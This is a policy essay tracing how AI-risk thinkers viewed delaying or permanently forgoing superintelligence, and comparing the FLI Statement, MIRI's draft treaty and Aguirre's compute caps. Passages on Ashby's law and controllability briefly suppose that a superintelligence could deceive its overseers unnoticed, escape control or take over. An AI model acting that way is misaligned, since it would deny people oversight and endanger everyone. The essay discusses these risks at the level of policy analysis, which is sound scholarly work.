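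To illustrate the argument about order, suppose superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives, while nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance without a superintelligence to help and a 5 per cent chance with one. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 76 per cent chance of surviving both (0.8 × 0.95). If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). But if researchers used the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 5 per cent, the two orders would be equally safe, and any further reduction would make waiting safer. Bostrom didn't discuss this possibility in his policy section, although a year later he calculated that one percentage point of safety was worth ten million years of delay.

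His advice on nanotechnology was far more restrictive. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision. Other laboratories would soon follow, and dangerous replicators would be much easier to build than defences against them. He thought the only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until reliable defences were in place. International rules would temporarily limit the use of assemblers, and inspectors would monitor it thoroughly. Other countries would press any state that refused to join. If persuasion failed, they would have to use force, even against a state that had attacked nobody, though no more than necessary. He added that it might be right to compensate that state's people afterwards.

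This is a conditional prohibition with war as the last resort, so Bostrom had no objection in principle to holding back a technology until it was safe. He could have proposed the same kind of ban on superintelligence until researchers knew how to control it, but he doesn't say why he didn't. One possible reason is that he worried about nanotechnology mainly as a weapon, whereas he described badly programmed superintelligence as a mistake by its makers. Developers can avoid a mistake by being careful, but their care wouldn't stop a terrorist from using a weapon. This distinction is reasonable only if developers are careful, and they may not be if they are racing each other.

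Bostrom also recommended developing better surveillance, partly because it would make necessary regulations easier to enforce. His claim that people would evade bans therefore applied to the world as it was in 2002. A government that followed all his advice would make bans steadily more feasible, and would eventually have to reconsider the options he had dismissed as unenforceable.

### Strategies that need everyone

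In a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only a determined group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most of the relevant people and usually takes decades of campaigning. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. He considered speeding up a good technology a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one a difficult majoritarian strategy. He thought giving up a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He wrote that a world that depends on unanimity is doomed, just as someone who keeps dealing from a pack of cards will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

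He therefore wanted a small group to build a safe AI before anybody built an unsafe one. This would be extremely difficult, since the group would have to succeed on its first attempt. But he thought raising a hundred million dollars was still vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. He didn't expect enhanced human minds to arrive in time to help. He also didn't find it plausible that humanity would continue indefinitely without any mind exceeding the present limits of intelligence.

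Yudkowsky's classification is useful, but it leaves out time. A permanent ban needs the cooperation of everybody who will ever be able to build superintelligence. A twenty-year ban needs only those who could otherwise build it within twenty years, which might be a handful of companies and governments. The ace of clubs will turn up eventually, but the chance of avoiding it for the next five cards is better than 90 per cent. Yudkowsky described slowing down as only difficult, and he gave no argument that it was harder than designing a safe superintelligence at the first attempt.

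Writers in the same circle usually concentrated on technical work. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series on strategy, lists options including forming a team to build a friendly AI, differential technological development and research on confining AI systems. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues answered Joy that AI could bring enormous benefits and that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce.

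### Early proposals for a ban

Some people did want to stop AI development. Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist, called for immediate war to the death against machines before anyone had built a computer. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, writing mainly about genetic engineering, suggested stopping research on human-level AI as well. He cited as precedents China giving up ocean voyages in the 1400s and Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s.

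Critics replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a permanent ban. But China held back on ships and Japan on guns for generations, which is quite encouraging for anyone who wants a long delay. The examples are still weak evidence about superintelligence, because each country acted alone while others kept using both.

Some writers also proposed temporary bans. Grant Wilson suggested a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a technology raised a reasonable level of concern. If it did, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, though he later decided this wouldn't work. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in computing depends on a few expensive chip factories, which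 regulators could easily find.

By 2015, most writers who had considered broad relinquishment rejected it. They argued that a ban would drive the research to other countries and that no clear line separated safe AI research from dangerous research. AI was also easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Human-level AI probably had no substitute, unlike the pesticide DDT and ozone-destroying chemicals, and nobody had ever permanently given up such a general and useful technology. Some who rejected relinquishment for these reasons still supported international regulation, which faced many of the same obstacles, because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes.

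### From *Superintelligence* to the Long Reflection

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept the principle of differential technological development but no longer treated early superintelligence as the obvious goal. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, lists slowing the development of machine superintelligence among the policies that decision-makers might consider. Bostrom also wrote that when a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, scientists respond that the cut would be futile because somebody, somewhere, will develop any sufficiently powerful technology. According to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), he apparently rejected this argument.

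Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains, a white ball is a technology that greatly increases human welfare, while a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semianarchic default condition", in which there is limited policing, limited global governance and many people with widely varying motives.

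Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, humanity could avoid devastation by halting technological development or by changing how the world is governed. Bostrom dismisses a general halt as hardly realistic, since it would mean stopping inventive activity almost everywhere, and adds that the losses would make it an existential catastrophe in itself. He allows that narrower restrictions might be worthwhile, but gives much more attention to preventive policing and global governance.

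Toby Ord proposes something closer to a long delay. In an interview with Andy Fitch for a blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, he compared the present period to a narrow ledge that humanity has to cross, rather than a cliff edge it can simply step back from. The immediate task is to achieve "existential security", which means getting past the current dangers and setting up lasting protection against new ones. Only then would the Long Reflection begin. It could last for centuries, and people would discuss questions such as how to govern other planets and how far to alter their own bodies, without having to take the first option that came along.

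Ord didn't say in the interview whether humanity would build superintelligence before or after the Long Reflection. If superintelligence comes first, people will have made one of the most dangerous and least reversible decisions in history before the careful discussion starts. If the Long Reflection comes first, somebody has to enforce a ban for centuries, and existential security has to be achievable without superintelligent help. Ord also warned that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

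| Text | Preferred course | On "not yet" | On "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Superintelligence early, before nanotechnology | Proposes it for nanotechnology | Humanity must face the dangers anyway |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A small group builds safe AI first | Difficult, because it needs a majority | Impossible, because it needs everyone |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Change the order of technologies | Slower development is an option | Important capabilities will arrive unless research stops |
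| Bostrom, 2019 | Stronger policing and global governance | Narrow restrictions may help | A general halt is unrealistic and itself a catastrophe |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential security, then the Long Reflection | Centuries of discussion before the largest choices | An irrevocable freeze could be a catastrophe |
| Grace, 2022 | Seriously consider slowing AI | Probably worth trying | Delay is unlikely to last for ever |

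### Why permanent relinquishment dropped out

Early strategists might have rejected giving up superintelligence permanently because it was an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because they thought nobody could enforce it, or because they wanted what superintelligence would bring.

The definition of existential catastrophe can't be why people first rejected relinquishment, because Max More and Kurzweil had already done so in 2000, and Bostrom wrote the first version of his paper defining the term in 2001. Even in that paper, he used the definition to defend technological civilisation as a whole, and his argument against bans on particular technologies was that some people would evade them. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that relinquishment works only if everyone takes part, which would be just as true if a world without superintelligence were the best possible outcome. In 2019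 Bostrom argued both that relinquishment would be impractical and that it would be an existential catastrophe, but he was discussing a halt to invention in general.

The definition of existential catastrophe is hard to separate from the wish for benefits, because Bostrom considers stagnation a grave loss largely because of the benefits humanity would miss. Calling it an existential catastrophe never to build superintelligence is therefore much the same objection as saying that we would miss out on cures and space settlement. It is easier to distinguish the belief that humanity couldn't give up superintelligence from the belief that it shouldn't. Most early strategists held both, so we can't tell from their writings which belief alone would have led them to set that option aside.

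In a 2022 passage that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that people can't simply decide not to build human-level AI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He thought that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only postpone the deadline. By 2025 he was arguing for a halt. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online companion to his book with Nate Soares, says governments would have to ensure nobody used AI chips to develop more capable systems. It favours exceptions for medical AI that has adequate oversight and isn't dangerously general.

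In 2022, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, still held that never building advanced AI would be the worst catastrophe in history. If that judgement had been his main reason for rejecting a halt, he should have kept rejecting one. His change of position suggests that feasibility mattered more, although he could also support a halt because he expected it to end one day.

Another explanation is that the early strategists thought they had a better plan. Yudkowsky had hoped that a small group could build a safe superintelligence first. A global ban looks like a poor use of effort to someone with a promising local solution, and much more attractive once that solution fails. In Grace's mock dialogue about this history, some people propose to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When others then suggest not building dangerous AI, the first group objects that coordinating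 so many people would be delusional.

The stated reasons may not have been the real ones. Grace lists motives she had heard or suspected, which people are less likely to put in a policy paper. A delay of some decades hardly matters to posterity, but it could mean that people alive today die just before a utopia. Figuring out how minds work is fascinating, and many people dislike getting in the way of somebody else's work or sounding like Luddites. AI safety researchers also had friends at the companies they would have had to oppose.

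The argument that a ban cannot be enforced is convenient for anyone with these motives, because it lets a person who wants superintelligence reject a ban without saying how much risk to everybody else they would accept to get it. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but not to assume it is false. The Soviet biological weapons programme happened, whatever the motives of the people who mention it. Grace describes conversations in her own part of a large community, so her list does not show how common these motives were.

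### Whether "not yet" went the same way

Objections to never building superintelligence may have hurt the case for delay more than the case for a permanent ban. Grace wrote in 2022 that people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing it down, though many agreed that they shouldn't speed it up. One objection she had heard was "build powerful AI never and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun?" That is a fair question about a permanent ban, but it doesn't address a proposal to delay for a few more years of safety research.

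She also suspected people of the opposite mistake of assuming that a delay is worthless if it can't last forever, though she called this a weak guess and possibly unfair. Someone who makes both mistakes will reject a delay whether it might become permanent or is sure to end. Yet by Bostrom's own calculations, a temporary delay is often the best choice.

Some early strategists went further and considered speeding AI up. Grace quotes Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2015 that faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, because the world would spend less time exposed to risks other than AI. Bostrom made the same argument in 2002. Its weakness is that faster progress may also leave less time to make AI safe.

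Some of the neglect is understandable, because in 2002 or 2008 no company was close to building superintelligence and a pause would have had little to stop. Grace acknowledges that people had thought seriously about differential progress and about coordinating to slow down later, for example when companies were about to deploy a dangerous system. But she found a lack of work on slowing AI at the time she was writing. Her idea of slowing includes halting some kinds of work until researchers can be strongly confident that they are safe, which she notes might mean permanently giving up systems that are intrinsically unsafe.

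### Can temporary restraint work?

Grace listed cases against the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of children, though as far as she knew, countries had not explicitly agreed to avoid them. People can also be slow to develop useful inventions that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

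AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* finds that social attitudes and regulation strongly influence whether people pursue a technology. If Pfizer had broken the rules by deliberately infecting volunteers to test its covid vaccine, the damage to its reputation might have been worse than any fine. Companies may therefore hold back to protect their reputations even where there are few inspectors.

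These cases don't show that people could give up superintelligence permanently. Most of the restraints were partial, some have ended, and a scientist in China did edit the genes of human babies before the authorities imprisoned him. Unlike that breach, a single uncontrolled superintelligence might endanger the world. The cases are much better evidence about delay. If social disapproval and regulation can hold back a profitable technology for thirty years, they might give safety researchers time they badly need.

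A ban also needs less enforcement if governments and companies believe the danger is real. Grace illustrates this with a game between two rivals. Each side that builds the technology spends one unit. If only one side builds, it takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance, d, that a disaster makes each side lose ten units instead.

If your rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20d to you and holding back is worth 0, so building is better only if d is below 45 per cent. If your rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10d and holding back is worth −10, so building is better as long as d is below 90 per cent. When d is below 45 per cent, each side therefore builds regardless of what the other does. Above 90 per cent, neither builds, even without a treaty. In between, each side wants to do what the other does, so an agreement to hold back can last if both trust it.

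Grace set d at 50 per cent, in the middle range, and stressed that she had made up the numbers. Extinction is much more than ten times as bad as paying for a research project. Giving it a larger penalty would lower the first threshold but not the second, because once your rival builds, you face the same risk of disaster whether or not you build. Winning the race might be worth much more than ten units, which would raise both thresholds. The model also assumes that both sides agree about the danger. If one side puts d at 80 per cent and the other at 10, the second side will build. A cautious government might therefore do more for a treaty by convincing its rival of the danger than by hiring more inspectors.

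### Replies to the case for slowing down

Some of Grace's readers objected that a slowdown could make a later AI takeover easier. If researchers stop training larger models while chips go on improving, somebody who resumes the work could make a sudden leap, which would give people fewer chances to notice and correct problems than gradual progress would. This is a good objection to a pause that covers only research, but limits on chips would reduce the danger. The danger also depends on what people do during the pause, because a sudden leap matters less if they have learned how to control superintelligence.

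Another reader thought that progress on safety was held up mostly by a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out, and only partly by the speed of AI development. If so, a delay helps only to the extent that researchers use it to find those ideas and train those people.

A more general objection was that technological progress has been the main reason for humanity's success, so there should be a strong presumption against stopping almost any technology. Campaigners against AI often rely on complaints about lost jobs, copyright or misinformation, and similar complaints could justify stopping much technological progress. The objection is reasonable, since an alliance with many different grievances may struggle to end a ban even after researchers have solved the safety problem. However, both this presumption and Dertouzos's advice to wait for evidence are weaker for a technology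 whose first serious failure might leave no chance to recover.

Slowing AI became a much more common goal among people worried about extinction around the time Grace published her essay, though it is hard to tell how much she contributed. Bostrom's definition did not change. If it had been the main obstacle to thinking about delay, people would have had to revise or reject it first, and there is little sign that they did. They seem to have changed their minds about how soon the danger would arrive and what governments might be persuaded to do.

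## Whether proposed bans on superintelligence would count as permanent

A ban on superintelligence could be a delay, a conditional prohibition or permanent relinquishment, depending on what it forbids, what would lift it, who decides and how they enforce it. None of the leading proposals is for a permanent ban. But a conditional ban can still last forever if nobody can meet its conditions, or if the people in charge never agree that the conditions have been met.

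### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last at least until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have now signed. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

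The Statement calls for a conditional prohibition, but its wording is loose. The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient for ending the ban, so a government could agree that both had been met and still keep it. The Statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be, whose public has to agree, who would judge, or how anyone would enforce the ban. People who want superintelligence in ten years and people who never want it could both sign. Zvi Mowshowitz took the ban to be temporary, as shown by his title, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

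### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by a team at MIRI, proposes a treaty in which countries would agree not to develop superintelligence "by any means". Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so the draft treaty would also prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also ban research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips. People could keep using existing models, and there would be exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

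The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date, but they intend it to last only while AI development remains catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. The final stage of their plan is the safe implementation of superintelligence. In explaining the plan, they suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI reliably do what people want) and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also wait for strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build one. However, the draft articles on duration and revision set no condition for ending the ban.

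The decision would belong to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council could amend the agreement only by consensus, so each member would have a veto, while other countries could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. It would provide that protection, but it would also let a single member keep the ban in place even if there were good reasons to end it.

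The draft schedules a review conference every three years. Suppose the two governments consider ending the ban at each one, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of being in favour. Both would be in favour at 4 per cent of conferences, so the ban would last 75 years on average. If the Council grew to five members with the same chances, the average would be more than 9,000 years. Real votes would not be independent, since strong evidence of safety would tend to persuade everyone at once. But a government behind in AI would have a reason to block repeal if the ban was holding its rival back.

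A country can withdraw with a year's notice, but withdrawing gives it no legal way to build superintelligence. Before it leaves, it has to disable or hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making more. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. A government that became convinced it could build superintelligence safely would therefore have to persuade its rivals or risk war with them.

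Inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters, and officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues want the research ban because the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability has been falling by about two thirds a year, which would eventually make even home computers dangerous. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to track a good share of them. This might keep a narrow ban from having to expand to everybody's computers, though they admit that a few people working on a different kind of AI could be very hard to detect.

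The treaty would leave countries with most of what they would need to resume development. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, which would force a country that broke the agreement to spend perhaps a decade or more rebuilding. They chose to keep the chips so that people could use existing AI. Keeping them would let a country cheat sooner, but it would also let governments resume development fairly soon after deciding to.

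The treaty follows the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty also ties the danger to "present methods". Better methods and understanding would therefore remove the reason for the ban.

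Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people as intelligent as today's could find such methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that they would use the time to make some humans more intelligent, and those people would then work on alignment. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Copying brains onto computers might produce faster researchers, but he thinks the technology is still quite far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

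Human enhancement would give humanity a second way to escape permanent stagnation, since sufficiently enhanced people could reach technological maturity without lifting the ban on machine superintelligence.

### Aguirre's caps on computation

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants to close "the gates" to superintelligence and to full artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems that lack at least one of the three would stay legal, and he calls the controllable ones "Tool AI". To prevent superintelligence, he would cap the total computation behind any AI's output at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit for training, and cap an AI's running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. He would discourage autonomous general systems below the caps by requiring licences and making their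 developers strictly liable for harm.

Governments would enforce the caps largely through the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless it regularly received a new permission signal. Several governments could share the power to send that signal. Regulators could raise such a cap about as easily as they had imposed it, because the chips, factories and engineers would still be there.

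Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He offers his plan as a way to gain time and control over the process, and in the chapter *Engineering the future* he describes people as choosing not to replace themselves "at least for a while". In the last chapter, *The choice before us*, he writes that humanity could still go further with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision but does not describe a procedure for this.

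### The three proposals compared

All three proposals are conditional prohibitions. None sets a date on which its ban would end, so none is merely a delay.

| Proposal | What it forbids | What would lift it | Who decides | Enforcement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | At least scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified | Not specified | Conditional prohibition |
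| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | Safety conditions, still open | United States and China, by consensus | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort | Conditional prohibition with no end date |
| Aguirre | Computation above a cap; unlicensed general systems | Safety guarantees and global dialogue | Governments, then humanity as a whole | Controls on chips, liability, licences | Conditional prohibition |

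### The argument for "never"

Aguirre's proposed ban could be lifted, but one of his arguments could support making it permanent. He appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, which roughly states that a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways of behaving. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern would control nothing, because the company acts so much faster and in so many more ways. He thinks the claim that superintelligence can't be controlled "approaches a mathematical fact". If he is right, no amount of safety research will make it controllable, and people who insist on control should never build it.

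Ashby's law is less decisive than this suggests, because people rarely need to control everything a system does. A passenger can tell a taxi driver where to go without knowing how to drive. The passenger does depend on the driver's honesty, and a superintelligence might be able to deceive people without their noticing. This is a serious difficulty, but it concerns whether people can give a machine the right aims and check that they have succeeded, which the law doesn't settle. Aguirre himself hopes in a note that somebody could build a general intelligence with provable safety properties by methods totally different from today's.

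Aguirre's other reason would apply even to a benevolent superintelligence. If machines think, plan and create for us, he writes, we will be "spoiled children", and the future will belong to them however well they treat us. Someone who considers human self-government essential to a good future could reasonably reject superintelligence forever for this reason, without believing that it would kill anyone. But Aguirre also accepts that people might one day decide that machines would run the world better and hand it over to them. His ban could therefore end in more circumstances than the Statement's, which requires that superintelligence be controllable. If superintelligence could be made benevolent but not controllable, the Statement's ban would be permanent, while Aguirre's might end.

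It is unclear how many people want superintelligence never to be developed. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In the survey, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while 5 per cent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. A majority also thought either that AI at the level of human experts should never be developed or that developers should first confirm that it can be controlled and made safe.

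The analysis counts those two answers together as "not bought in", although one would give up superintelligence permanently and the other would prohibit it conditionally. The combined figure is good evidence that few Americans want companies to race ahead, but it doesn't show how many would keep a ban once superintelligence was safe. The institute also organised the Statement, so its choice of wording and categories deserves some caution.

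### Exits that might never open

A conditional prohibition is effectively permanent if people would never realistically lift it. The clearest case is a condition that nobody can meet, and proof of safety may be one. Engineers can already prove that some short programs have certain properties, and Aguirre expects AI to extend such proofs to far more complex systems, perhaps even proving that a human can always switch the system off. But a proof covers only the property that somebody has written down. Whether a program harms anyone also depends on how the world responds, so a proof that it harms nobody would have to rely on a model of the world that might be wrong. The condition is much easier to meet if "proof" means what it does in a courtroom or a drug trial.

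Requiring scientific consensus raises a similar problem. Suppose that "broad consensus" means 90 per cent of experts, and that 15 per cent believe for theoretical reasons that nobody can control a superintelligence. The ban would then stay in place even if evidence persuaded every other expert that control was possible, though the same evidence would end it if the threshold were 75 per cent. Expert opinion is currently far from either threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task.

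The ban may also prevent people from getting the evidence required to lift it. A long record of making weaker systems safe would be encouraging, but sceptics could fairly object that a superintelligence might behave differently, and nobody could test one without building it. Carlsmith therefore wants restraint to allow safety research on real AI systems. He suggests standards for each new level of capability, with a realistic way to meet them, instead of a single pause that ends when researchers have solved the whole problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that work on more capable systems is what makes the present situation dangerous.

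Even a safe design might not get permission. Carlsmith points out that within one country, a company can show its secret methods to a regulator that doesn't compete with it, but no such neutral body exists between the United States and China. If American developers submitted a safety case to an international agency with Chinese staff, the US government would expect the algorithms to leak, and any secret Chinese project could use them. Both governments might want a way to approve safe systems and still be unable to agree on one. Carlsmith considers this a significant barrier, though he thinks AI-assisted verification or more neutral evaluators might help.

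A ban would be much less likely to become permanent if it ended whenever governments disagreed about keeping it. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, which end a measure on a set date, as a protection against entrenched power. If MIRI's treaty lapsed unless both governments renewed it every three years, then with the chances used earlier it would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving each conference and would last about eight years on average instead of 75. This would be a great improvement if superintelligence were safe by then, but otherwise it would be very dangerous, because a single government could end the protection for everyone.

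Very strict conditions for lifting a ban also create risk, because other dangers continue while people wait. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or near-unanimity for this reason. He uses an illustrative risk of 0.1 per cent a year for existential catastrophes from causes other than AI. Suppose that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. It falls to 1 per cent after about 28 years, and from then on each year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. A ban that required a risk of one in a million would last another 87 years. Those years would remove almost all of the remaining 1 per cent risk but add an 8 per cent chance of some other catastrophe.

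Defenders of strict conditions can reply that governments can lift a ban they have kept too long, but they can't undo an extinction. Scher and colleagues say that their agreement has to allow for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that leaders could still settle for a shorter one. Aguirre argues that if we wait until superintelligence is guaranteed to be safe, "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards. This is plausible for a wait of a few years, but at the present rate of about 60 million deaths a year, some three billion people would die during a fifty-year wait.

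Supporters of a ban can also reply that it is more likely to fail than to last for ever. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1 per cent of the computing power of a paused leader would catch up in about four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing a disaster for at least a few years, but he doubts that anyone could sustain a ban for decades. This is a fairly good answer to the fear that a ban would be permanent, but it offers supporters little comfort because they want the ban to hold.

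### What people could have without superintelligence

Carlsmith thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be "a serious mistake", and that people won't really have the option because their efforts at restraint will be too imperfect. But he doesn't think people need superintelligent agents to get most of the benefits such agents could offer.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three ways to escape losing control of AI. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, as under a ban. They *handle* it if they build such agents but can't safely use their main abilities, perhaps limiting the agents to mathematics. They *solve* it if they can use those abilities safely. He calls any safe outcome that gives up the main benefits of superintelligence a "costly non-failure", and he would accept one if necessary.

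Carlsmith suggests that people might avoid the problem and still get the main benefits of superintelligence from AI that has no goals of its own, from systems that are superhuman only in some fields, or from fast machines only slightly cleverer than humans. Enhanced people or copies of human brains might also provide these benefits. He counts the benefits as secured if people could have them, even if they choose not to, much as Bostrom counts a civilisation as mature if it could easily develop technologies that it doesn't use.

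He doesn't estimate what share of the benefits these substitutes would provide, and the share would vary with the task. If testing a drug takes five years, a superintelligence that designs it in a day, rather than the month a lesser AI needs, shortens the whole process by less than 2 per cent. In mathematics, where almost all the time goes into thinking, the difference could be enormous. Aguirre believes that people using Tool AI would lose "surprisingly little", though he admits that curing every disease would take longer. Carlsmith expects the losses to be greater than Aguirre hopes, and writes that losing the main benefits for ever could be catastrophic.

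For this reason he regards both a global pause and a reliance on Tool AI as transitional. In his earlier notes, also called *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he explains that people who avoid the problem must either prevent superintelligent agents from ever being built or eventually face them. The benefit he cares about most is help with that transition, such as making the next generation of AI safe and improving cooperation between governments, and he thinks AI short of superintelligence might be able to provide it. A ban that stopped AI well below that level, as MIRI's limits on training might, would leave the work to human researchers, and a safe design could take far longer.
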